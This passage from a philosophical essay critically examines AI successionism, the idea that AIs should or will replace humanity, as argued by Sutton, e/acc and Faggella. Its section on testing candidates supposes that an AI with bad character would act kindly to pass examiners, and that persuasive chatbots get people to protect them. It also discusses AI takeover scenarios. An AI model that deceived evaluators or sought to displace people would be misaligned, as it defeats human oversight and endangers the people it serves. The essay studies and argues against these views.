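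The same machines can be a good idea in one case and a terrible one in the other because the alternatives differ. If humanity is certain to die out, the alternative to successors is nobody at all, so even a small chance that they would have good conscious lives is a gain. That chance doesn't have to reach the break-even probability that applied to Shiller's proposal. G. A. Cohen's bias towards keeping existing things is no objection either, since the successors wouldn't replace anything we could keep. But if humanity could continue, building successors to replace it would prevent all the human lives that would otherwise have followed.

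It also matters whether the successors are to blame for humanity's extinction. Sauchelli imagines AIs that try to help people after an environmental catastrophe but fail to save them. AIs like these could take humanity's place with a clear conscience, unlike AIs that had killed people off, even if both inherited the same world.

Even blameless successors might make things worse if they suffered, because an empty planet contains no suffering. Chandaria and colleagues repeat the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious machines might suffer on an enormous scale, since people could copy them and run them at high speed. Robots that compete for energy on a ruined planet and know that they will wear out might not have good lives. Anyone who cannot tell whether the robots would feel anything cannot rule out that they would suffer.

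It is also hard to be sure that extinction is unavoidable. A civilisation able to build a population of humanoid robots would have factories and plenty of power, and could probably keep at least a few thousand people alive in sealed shelters. The robots could nurse the sick, since no virus could infect them. If people spent those resources on copies of themselves while there was still a chance of saving some humans, the successors would be part of the reason humanity died out.

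## Richard Sutton and effective accelerationism: the argument from inevitability

The case for successors as a fallback assumes that nobody can save humanity. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that nobody can stop more intelligent beings from taking over, and that we should be proud to have made them. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

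Sutton gave a talk on "AI succession" in 2023. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". Clark (2023), one of Anthropic's founders, gave a milder summary in his newsletter, *Import AI 340*. By his account, Sutton did not claim that the machines would kill anyone, and expected that a careful transition could give our species a "comfortable retirement".

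### Four steps to succession

Sutton set out the argument most plainly in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus about how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will reach superintelligence.
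4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises a speech he gave in Shanghai that month, which set out the same four steps.

If all four of Sutton's steps are true, they make disempowerment very likely, but they leave open whether replacement will follow. One of the two futures he calls inevitable is the one transhumanists want, in which augmented humans might still be our descendants. Gaining power over a species is also different from ending it. Chimpanzees still exist, although humans have long had power over them.

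The first step matters because a world government could forbid superintelligence. But countries sometimes cooperate without one. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Sutton could answer that cloning babies gives a country no military advantage, whereas AI promises both wealth and military power. A ban would also have to hold for ever, since a single success in building superintelligence would defeat it. This is a good answer, and it suggests that cooperation might only delay the handover. Even so, an extra century would matter a great deal to the people who lived in it.

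Sutton seems to worry that cooperation of this kind might work. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and urged his audience to resist them. He fears that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everything down. This fear is reasonable, but authorities that strong could presumably delay superintelligence too.

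The second and third steps are more secure, as long as no date is attached to them. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. AI has advanced quickly enough to make the third step look likely even if the second never happens, because engineers can train a system without understanding how it thinks.

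The fourth step holds better between species than within one. Physicists worked out how to build an atomic bomb, but presidents and generals decided what to do with it. Intelligence helps people get power, but so do money, numbers and already being in charge. A machine might have all of these one day, since it could copy itself and run companies, but that depends partly on whether people hand them over.

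Sutton told Patel that the four steps seem "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them. If each step were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four would hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That would be high enough to worry about, but people would not normally call an outcome inevitable if they thought they had a one-in-three chance of avoiding it.

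### From dust to design

Sutton also has a reason to welcome succession. He asks Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He says history has four great stages from that point of view: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities.

An older set of slides by Sutton presents the last two stages as the Age of Replicators and the Age of Design. The timeline starts with the big bang and the formation of the Earth, reaches the first replicators 3.7 billion years ago, and continues through sex, nervous systems and language to computers. It has a question mark in place of dates for artificial intelligence and superintelligence.

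Sutton uses "replicator" to mean something we can copy without really understanding it. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child, but they don't know how the child's intelligence works. He thinks that once we understand intelligence, we will be able to design and change it as we like, and that the AIs we design will design others.

By this definition, today's AI systems are closer to replicators. A company can make a million copies of a language model, but its engineers can't fully explain why the model behaves as it does. Patel has much the same worry about giving so much power, so fast, to "entities we don't fully understand". Sutton would say that we are only at the beginning of the new age and that today's models are a passing fixation. If so, the time to be proud of the transition is after we have understood the machines, which would be a reason to wait.

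The sequence also looks like progress partly because Sutton chose what to put in it. Someone else could follow dust, stars, planets and life with parasites or nuclear weapons. To show that the later stages are better than the earlier ones, somebody has to say what is good about them. Most of us are glad that planets gave rise to life because we like being alive and are fond of other living things, but that reason would not make a transition that ended our lives good.

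### Three claims in one

People often use the word "succession" to make three claims at once: that it will happen, that it would be good, and that we should not resist it. A person can accept any one of these without the others. Someone with an incurable illness may know that she will soon die, think it a great misfortune, and still decide against another round of chemotherapy. Someone else might think a world of happy machines would be wonderful but expect that nobody will ever build it.

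In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave to mathematicians in February, Sutton (2026) suggests seeing AI as a step that the universe was bound to take, "in which case it should be embraced". He moves quickly from a prediction to a recommendation with the phrase "in which case". As David Hume pointed out, we can't conclude what ought to be the case from what is the case without a further value judgement. If it is going to rain all weekend, for example, it doesn't follow that we should be pleased about it.

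Sutton needs a premise such as "we should embrace whatever is inevitable", which is plainly false, since wars and epidemics have sometimes been inevitable too. If he says instead that we should embrace *this* inevitable thing because it would be good, its inevitability adds nothing to the argument, and he has to show that it would be good. His evidence for that is mainly that humans have long tried to understand their own minds, that designing minds would be a triumph for science, and that the world's present situation is "pretty bad". These are reasons to want the knowledge, and perhaps some changes in how people live, but they don't show that the machines would treat anybody better.

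Patel presses Sutton on this, saying that future Nazis would be human, but we would not be happy to hand power to them. If he had lived in Russia in the 1900s, he says, he would have agreed that the tsar was governing badly, but he would have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind. Sutton replies that most people already have little control over nation states or atomic bombs, and that we should avoid feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". He thinks it better to work on local goals, such as our own families, than to insist that the whole future evolve as we would like.

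This advice makes some sense, but people can't attend to their families while ignoring a decision about whether anyone will have families. A father whose house is in the path of a new reservoir, for example, has to deal with the reservoir in order to look after his family.

Inevitability excuses some things. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if humans could not prevent succession, we could not blame them for failing to. They might also be right not to fight the machines in a hopeless war that would kill millions. But inevitability does not excuse someone who makes the inevitable happen sooner or in a worse way. A doctor who lets a forty-year-old patient die of a treatable infection can't excuse himself by saying that she would have died eventually.

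An AI researcher might say that if she didn't build the successor, somebody else would. This may show that her resignation would change little, but it doesn't make her work admirable, and it becomes less true as more people refuse. It would also be odd for her to take pride in the work, since she can hardly claim credit for something that would have happened without her. Sutton accepts that an inevitable succession could still turn out well or badly, so being certain that it will happen gives her more reason to work toward a good outcome.

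### Verdon and the will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, wants to speed up the process. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022, and has since started a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports that Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" and that the investor Marc Andreessen has called its thinkers his "patron saints".

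In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base effective accelerationism (e/acc) on physics. They argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, meaning roughly energy too spread out to do any more work. Living things do this, and those that copy themselves do more of it. Intelligence helps them find further sources of energy, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale. They conclude that the universe favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc aims to follow "the will of the universe" by helping those futures arrive sooner.

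Humans are not essential to this plan. According to Jezos and bayeslord, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", because most of the universe's energy lies far from Earth and minds will need other bodies to reach it. They are not worried that these successors might feel nothing, because they expect consciousness to emerge once intelligence becomes complex enough, and conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence for either prediction, and the success of bacteria, which have thrived for billions of years presumably without feeling anything, casts doubt on the second.

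Other statements from the movement are friendlier. Truthdig quotes an issue of the e/acc newsletter that answers the question "Do you want to get rid of humans?" with "No", and adds that human flourishing is one of its core values. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has said that e/acc means more humans as well as more AIs. Torres suspects this is marketing. It may be, but e/acc is a loose movement on social media, and Tan may also just disagree with Verdon.

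Verdon has said in an interview that preferring "team human" is a genetic bias like preferring one's tribe, and that humans are badly adapted to life on other planets, so something else will go to the stars. Our poor adaptation to other planets is a fair reason to send machines there, but it is no reason to give them Earth, to which we are very well adapted.

His own principles may even favour keeping humans. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They conclude that a civilisation should preserve variety so that it can adapt, and they use this to argue against regulation. But a world with both humans and machines has more variety than one with machines alone.

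### What the physics supports

The physical theory comes from Jeremy England, who calls the phenomenon dissipative adaptation. It builds on a result about how likely a process is to run backwards. In the simplest case,

*P*(forwards) / *P*(backwards) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

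Suppose an outside source keeps supplying a clump of matter with energy, as sunlight does to a pond. Sometimes the clump absorbs enough energy to change shape, then gives that energy off as heat. Because it has lost the heat, it can't easily change back. Shapes that absorb the energy well change more often, so over time the matter may come to look designed to absorb that particular kind of energy. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found the same effect in a simple quantum system, so the idea has some support beyond England's original theory.

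This is still far from establishing e/acc's claims. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), a review, calls the idea "still somewhat controversial" and explains that the equation compares the probability of a path with that of its own reversal. The equation does not show that the path is likelier than a completely different path from the same starting point. A smashed cup is very unlikely to reassemble itself, but this doesn't make it likely that anyone will drop the cup.

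Dissipation is only one term in England's full equation and need not be the decisive one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that which of two states is more likely depends on how near each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the matter can get there, how much energy it dissipates on the way and how consistently it does so. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury, which has no life, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun.

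The theory also applies only to systems that receive energy from outside. The Earth does, but so far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole does not. So even if England is right about systems such as ponds and planets, his theory does not show what the universe tends towards. England is more cautious than his admirers. A comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him as writing in 2015 that his theory "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and his colleagues stress that their argument makes no reference to self-replication or natural selection, and it is even further from being an argument about intelligence.

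Even if Verdon had the physics right, he would still need a reason for us to help. One reader of his notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body should pass to younger living things. The doctor may know a great deal about the nitrogen cycle, but that is no reason to refuse her treatment. For most of history, a large share of children also died of natural causes before they grew up, and we were right to change that.

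The universe doesn't want anything, so its "will" is only a figure of speech for a tendency to dissipate energy. If that tendency were as strong as gravity, nobody would need a movement to support it. If people can choose whether to go along with it, they need a reason besides the fact that it exists. That reason can't just be that dissipating energy is good in itself, because that would imply we ought to burn down forests.

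An accelerationist might answer that values evolve too. Societies that value growth will outlast those that don't, so people will eventually approve of whatever the physics favours. But the survivors could be wrong to approve. If a brutal empire conquered the world and taught every child to admire it, its victims would still have had good reason to fight.

### Whether the less intelligent should make way

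According to Slashdot's extract from the *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", Sutton asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them and so able to be. He compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people usually object to murder for reasons other than the sacredness of DNA, and those reasons also apply to wiping out humanity.

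The same question applies to groups of people. If the children of one country turned out to be far more intelligent than everyone else's, hardly anyone would say that the rest of the world should accept being displaced by them. Nor do we think that a man with a severe brain injury must give up his house to a physicist, however large the gap in intelligence between them. Sutton's warning against feeling entitled because "we are here first" would also sound very different if a settler gave it to the people whose land he wanted.

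Torres considers such views a form of eugenics. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Torres says that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups within the species to dominate the others, while transhumanists want a whole new species to take over. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the version that would eliminate biology altogether, whether by uploading people's minds or by building AIs entirely separate from us. Samuel met a biologist who was excited about merging humans with AI and assumed that only a select group of people would make it through.

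The label "eugenics" is too broad here, because eugenicists sterilised people against their will, while someone who uploads her own mind coerces nobody. If a successor came about without force, the worst feature of historical eugenics would be missing. But the objection does count against the idea that greater intelligence gives one group a better claim to the future than another. A successionist who relies on that idea has to explain why it applies to humans and machines but not to more and less intelligent humans. He could say that the gap between humans and machines is far bigger, but our example of the physicist suggests that the size of the gap isn't what protects people.

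*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends what it calls "territoriality" against this "cosmo-eugenicist attitude". On this view, people may protect themselves and their lineage, and may have goals without justifying them in objective terms. One reader replied that this could lead to succession anyway, because a man might grow so fond of an AI that he let it continue as his descendant instead of having children, out of ordinary feelings rather than any cosmic theory. The reader is right that territoriality can't forbid this, but it permits the man to decide only about his own line, not for others who may want human descendants.

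### Morality without a cosmic standpoint

The philosopher Shannon Vallor denies that there is a universal standpoint from which machines could be morally better than us. In her view, morality belongs to a particular kind of life. Things like honesty and care matter so much to humans because we are social animals who are easily hurt and depend on one another. A being that nobody could hurt, and that needed no one, would not be better at this kind of morality. Samuel similarly argues in Vox that value is always value *to* someone, as Bernard Williams did when he said that humans are important to us.

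Neither of them wants to keep humanity exactly as it is. Samuel quotes Vallor describing the view that value lies in a fixed set of traits that only humans have as "the naive version of humanism." Vallor's view also allows for duties to machines, since creatures who know what it is to suffer can care about the suffering of others, as many people care about the suffering of animals.

Sutton would struggle to answer her by appealing to the point of view of the universe. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that we can all agree on. If he doubts that there are, he can't also claim that the universe's latest stage is an improvement by some universal standard.

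Sutton's best reply is to drop his appeal to the universe and argue for coexistence. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto where Sutton argued that people with different goals manage to live together, and that people and AIs could do the same. He suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools, and said it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. This argument appeals to ordinary human morality, and Vallor could accept much of it. It is much better than the argument about dust and stars, but it supports sharing the world with machines and gives no reason to let them replace us.

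It is also hard to reconcile with his fourth step. People with different goals cooperate partly because each can help or harm the others. In Singapore Sutton said that AIs raised in a world where cooperation is rational will cooperate, and that we ought to change the world instead of the AI. But if power goes to the most intelligent until they need nothing from us, it may no longer be rational for them to cooperate with us, unless they care what happens to us. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about states that no longer need their citizens. To keep the AIs cooperating, we would have to influence what they care about, which means changing the AIs.

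At the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, offered the reassurance that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moa, a giant flightless bird, is one instance. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted it to extinction within a few centuries, for food rather than out of hostility.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. I agree that it is important, but a change that nobody can stop is not voluntary for those who don't want it. If change should be voluntary, people are entitled to refuse a successor, and Sutton should want them to be able to enforce that refusal.

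## Daniel Faggella's worthy successor: what an AI would need to deserve our place

Richard Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to end up in charge, whatever they are like. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, also expects humanity to hand over the future one day, but he wants people to work out first which minds would deserve it. In the notes to *Joe Carlsmith* (2025), an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he says he is looking for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a worthy successor, which his essay *A Worthy Successor* defines as one so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

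This definition depends on what "you" would be glad of. Nina Panickssery could accept it and still say that no machine from outside the human line will ever qualify, because she wants her own kind to continue. To persuade her, Faggella has to say what would make a successor good enough that she ought to be glad of it.

### Consciousness and potentia

In an interview with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), Faggella discussed two traits of a worthy successor, consciousness and open-ended growth. A successor with open-ended growth keeps developing new abilities and new ways of living. Faggella calls these abilities "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that everything strives to go on existing. A being's potentia is all the powers it can use to do so. A sea snail's potentia includes clinging to a rock, while a person's includes building boats, curing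 infections and writing poems.

Each trait excludes successors that the other would allow. A machine that spread across the galaxy, inventing as it went but feeling nothing, would fail for lack of consciousness. One that spent eternity in a single unchanging state of bliss would be conscious, but it would not grow.

Faggella thinks that the growth from snails to humans brought kinds of value into the world that no snail could have imagined, and that there is far more to come. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes his Twitter description of a mind "above man as man is above rodents". It is plausible that some kinds of value are beyond us, since it would be a strange coincidence if the best things in the universe were exactly those that a primate could enjoy.

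But potentia is a kind of power, and power can serve any purpose. A dictator who conquers a second country gains new ways to survive, and so does a bacterium that becomes resistant to penicillin. Like Sutton's four stages of the universe, growth in potentia counts as progress only if something good comes of it. So Faggella needs a further criterion for how the successor uses its powers, or a reason to think that minds become better as they become more powerful.

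### The torch and the flame

Faggella compares humanity to a torch, and life, with its growing powers, to the flame. Every torch burns out, so he argues that people who care about the flame should want to pass it on rather than try to make one torch last forever.

A torch exists only to carry a flame, so it has no value once the flame has moved on. Comparing human beings to torches therefore invites the complaint G. A. Cohen made about people who treat a statue as a mere vessel of beauty. Someone who thinks human beings matter for their own sake will reject the comparison, and it gives her no reason to change her mind.

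Even if she accepts it, lighting one torch from another doesn't put out the first, and two torches give more light than one. The comparison therefore supports creating new kinds of minds much better than it supports ending our own.

Faggella's comparison with rodents has the same limitation. Humans can enjoy things that mice can't, but mice didn't have to die out for this, and there are still billions of them. To get from "AI could reach higher goods" to "we should give way", he must also assume that the AI could not reach these goods while we were still here, and that they would be worth more than everything we would lose. The first assumption is doubtful, since most of the universe's matter and energy is far from Earth. The second is hard to assess because, by his own account, we can't imagine these goods.

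### Two symposia

In June 2025 Faggella invited guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss the "posthuman transition". Tangermann reports in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* that some speakers thought AI could find deeper, universal values that humans have never known. Speakers also said we should teach machines to pursue "the good", and otherwise we might enslave something capable of suffering. Faggella held another symposium in New York that September.

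Faggella said he organised the San Francisco event because people at the big AI laboratories know that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to say so. If he is right, a private party is a good place to hear what they think, but there is little evidence that the guests were typical of the industry. The description of them comes from Faggella's own LinkedIn post, and a host has reason to make his guests sound important. The post mentions founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI", who may know little about what engineers at the largest laboratories believe.

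Not everyone who attended wanted a successor. At one of these invitation-only events, according to Vox, the former congressman Brad Carson said, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" People also go to such events to argue, meet investors or see the venue. To find out how common successionism is inside AI companies, someone would have to survey a random sample of their staff anonymously.

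Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has worked in Silicon Valley for decades, thinks that few people hold the view but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Futurism quotes him describing a feeling in those circles that people who favour humans over AI are infected with a "mind virus" and shouldn't be trusted. This is one man's impression, but if he is right about their influence, their small number is not very reassuring.

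Faggella told a reporter that, if anything, his group advocates "the slowing down of AI progress" so that people can make sure they are going in the right direction. This fits his definition, because anyone who believes that only some successors are worthy should be alarmed to see companies racing to build whichever one comes first.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit, who also worked on the paper about gradual disempowerment, has a theory about why successionism spreads. Most people who work on making AI more powerful know the argument that it could escape human control, but they keep building it. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Builders may also be sad that machines will make their talents obsolete, dread a catastrophe, and worry about ending up on the wrong side of history. And they have learned from the past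 few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI might kill them.

If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it can stop worrying and see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead. Kulveit describes cultural evolution as a search in which people recombine old ideas until some combination relieves the tension and catches on. The old ideas here include the claims that humans are only cruel apes, that preferring humans to AIs is like racism, that AIs are our children, and that nobody can stop progress.

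Chatbots may help spread these ideas too. Kulveit argues that without moderation, the chatbot characters that persist are the ones that get people to protect them, for example by claiming to be conscious or by forming emotional bonds. Companies, by contrast, train their products to seem harmless and sometimes to deny that they are conscious.

Kulveit's theory is plausible, but he supports it with quotations rather than interviews or experiments. He also says that builders more often relieve the tension in other ways, by telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI. His theory predicts that they will believe something comforting, but it doesn't explain why a few of them choose successionism. One of his readers suspected that many successionists had never felt any distress, because they had always assumed that progress was good.

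None of this could show that successionism is false. Kulveit thinks it is both false and dangerous, but he sets that question aside in his main argument and puts his objections in an appendix. A man who believes his missing brother is alive because he couldn't bear the alternative may be right, but his confidence isn't evidence, because he would be just as confident if his brother were dead. Similarly, if AI founders would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was true, the number who believe it is not evidence either way.

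The same goes for its opponents. Another reader pointed out that fear of AI can be flattering, since it lets people feel they know a very important secret. A third wondered whether believing that disaster is nearly certain might be comforting, because then nobody's failure to prevent it would make much difference. Most beliefs make somebody feel better, so that alone is not a reason to dismiss them.

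Kulveit replied to his critics that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people who examine the arguments see clear mistakes in them. That may be true of slogans about dumb apes, but Derek Shiller is a philosopher, and the mistakes in his arguments take a good deal of work to find.

### Rival standards for a good successor

Faggella has put his question to many other people, and their answers vary a great deal. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks we should step aside if the machines are conscious, according to the subtitle of his episode of The Trajectory. Robin Hanson's episode is titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. Another guest, David Weinbaum, thinks that intelligence should enlarge the range of possible goals and values, which is close to Faggella's idea of potentia.

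Rees's criterion is much too weak if it means that consciousness is enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explained why in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), where "unaligned" means roughly that the AI isn't trying to do what its makers want. He separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would be reasonable to give it control of the universe, two questions that people tend to confuse. A being can deserve concern and still be a terrible choice for that role. Nero, for example, was conscious, and it would have been wrong to torture him, but he ruled Rome badly.

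Christiano thinks many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, because they picture AIs as children. He suggests it would be just as accurate to picture them as companies. We can imagine our automated children spreading through space and making some strange kind of art, or an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of some strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either picture is accurate, and he argues that nobody should settle the matter with an analogy. But the company picture deserves at least as much attention as the child picture, since companies build AIs to do profitable work.

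He also explores a more demanding standard, based on reciprocity. Perhaps a good successor is one that would have treated us generously if our positions had been reversed. An advantage of this standard is that we don't have to share the successor's tastes. We could be glad to leave the world to beings whose art meant nothing to us if they would have done the same for us.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers a longer list in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He would want successors to be conscious. He would also be happier with them if they were separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and if they cared about things like art, philosophy and science. Some of these traits might arise without anyone trying to produce them. Even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them. But it would have no use for music, and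 a process that selected AIs purely for efficiency might remove any interest in music they started with.

Even if successors met all these conditions, Alexander would object to their killing us. He imagines that astronomers detect an alien fleet coming to exterminate humanity, and that the aliens have a rich civilisation. He would not be on their side. Their art might make the universe less bleak after our deaths, but it wouldn't give them a right to kill anyone.

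Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, would welcome a future full of strange minds that enjoyed their lives and cared about each other, but he doesn't expect one to come about by accident. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with nearly all our values, but without our dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Because losing even one part of human values could ruin the result, he thinks a good future needs minds that inherit our values in detail.

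The example supports Faggella's demand for open-ended growth. It also shows how much a short list of criteria can leave out, since few people would think to mention boredom if asked what makes life worth living.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky's fear seriously but, like Robin Hanson, sees that it could apply to other people as well as machines. Someone who took that fear to its logical conclusion might decide that nobody else could be trusted with any power. In *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he discusses how people who want to control the future can avoid ending up like Stalin.

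Carlsmith's essays on *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) recommend being gentle towards artificial minds without being naive. He tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers living among them in Alaska before one ate him. He also points out that the paperclip machine is so frightening partly because it kills people and takes what belongs to them, not only because it likes paperclips. A neighbour with a peculiar hobby is no threat if he stays out of our houses, and the same could be true of an AI with peculiar values.

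When Faggella asked him to describe a worthy successor, Carlsmith described a civilisation that had become wiser. According to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* (2025), he treats AI as a set of tools that might make us clearer thinkers and better philosophers, rather than as a replacement for humanity. Kulveit similarly argues that people are far from the limits of how wise they could be, individually or collectively, and that any decision about a handover should wait until they are closer. Yudkowsky's conversation with Faggella in January 2025 was about augmenting humans as a safer path.

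One of Kulveit's readers objected that biology improves people far more slowly than engineers improve AI. This is true and counts against waiting for more intelligent children to be born. It counts less against Carlsmith's proposal, because tools that help people think could improve as fast as AI does. But these tools can only help people who want to think better, and some will prefer tools that flatter them.

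Christiano, Alexander, Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Faggella can all imagine artificial minds that they would welcome, but none would accept just any mind that companies produced in a hurry. Kulveit accuses successionists of blurring this difference by defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then behaving as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get is good, which does not follow.

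### Testing a candidate

Applying these standards requires knowing whether a particular AI meets them. Testing for consciousness is already hard, as the disputes about Claude show. Testing for good character may be harder, because an AI with bad character has a reason to hide it. If it wants power and knows that only kind AIs will get any, it will act kindly.

Even a fairly good test would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that one in ten of the AIs that companies might build would be a worthy successor. A test passes 95 per cent of the worthy ones, but it also passes 20 per cent of the others, which have learned what examiners like to hear. The probability that an AI that passes is worthy is then

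(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.095 / 0.275

or about 35 per cent. A second test with the same error rates would raise this to about 71 per cent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, since an AI that can fool one panel of philosophers can probably fool another.

A persuasive AI would be even harder to judge. Kulveit notes that some characters played by GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, got people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would have wanted GPT-4o to run the world. Chatbots became good at persuasion without making much progress in moral philosophy. If a far more capable AI convinces everyone that it deserves the future, this may be evidence only of its skill at persuasion.

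Potentia is the hardest criterion to check, because a successor is supposed to reach goods that we can't imagine, and we won't be able to tell whether it has. An AI could fill the solar system with machinery and say that it was creating something beyond our understanding, and we couldn't verify that claim.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on philosophy, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. This would disempower humanity but need not lead to its replacement. The proposal is attractive because people in most past centuries held moral views that we now find appalling, and it would be sad to lock in our own mistakes. But it is hard to test an AI for values that it doesn't have yet. Examiners can check what it believes today and perhaps how it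 reasons, but they must trust that a thousand years of reasoning will lead to good values.

People usually deal with this kind of uncertainty by starting small or by keeping the power to reverse their choice. A company puts a new manager on probation, and a country holds another election after a few years. We could let AIs run a railway or a court, see how they did, and take the job back if they did it badly. This would teach us a lot, but it could never test how an AI behaves when nobody can take the job back, as would be the case after it replaced us. Because we couldn't undo our own replacement, the standard of proof ought to be much higher than for the railway, and it is not clear that any test could meet it.

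Waiting is also risky because, as one of Kulveit's readers pointed out, humanity might destroy itself in the meantime. That risk justifies keeping successors as insurance, but not letting them replace us before we have checked what they are like.

### Whether a worthy successor would want to replace us

A successor that deserved our place would presumably be kind and fair, and would care about what other beings want. Most people want to go on living and want their children to inherit the world. So a worthy successor would have a strong reason to leave us alone, and an AI's eagerness to be rid of us would be evidence that it wasn't worthy. Christiano's standard of reciprocity leads to the same conclusion, because an AI that would have been generous to us if it had been in our position would be unlikely to start by removing us.

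Faggella could reply that we are judging the successor by human morality. Kind people plough fields without worrying much about the mice that live there, and a mind as far above us as we are above rodents might have equally good reasons to disregard us. But mice that could choose their successors would be foolish to choose ones that would treat them as farmers do. The reply also takes away our reason for calling the successor worthy. If its morality is so far beyond ours that we can't expect it to spare us, we also can't tell whether that morality is better than ours or only different.

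A kind successor could still conclude, like the visitors in Bernard Williams's story, that the universe would be better without us. But even if it cared only about total welfare, it could spare some of us with very little loss of welfare, as Shiller's concession about small human communities showed. A wise being would also know that it might be wrong about ethics, as very clever people often have been. An AI willing to end a species against its members' wishes, for a small gain according to one disputed theory, would lack judgement, however high its potentia.

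If some people asked a worthy successor to take over and it agreed to do so for them, it would then have to decide what to do about everyone who had not asked.

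## The AI 2040 plan and who may decide to hand over the future

Hardly anyone outside the AI industry has asked an AI to take over, so anyone who plans to put AIs in charge has to explain what gives them the right to decide for everyone else. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, the most concrete account of how humans might hand over power on purpose. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

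### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, sets out a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, it would have arrived in 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country also accepts that if it broke the deal, the other could destroy its AI computers. The plan calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

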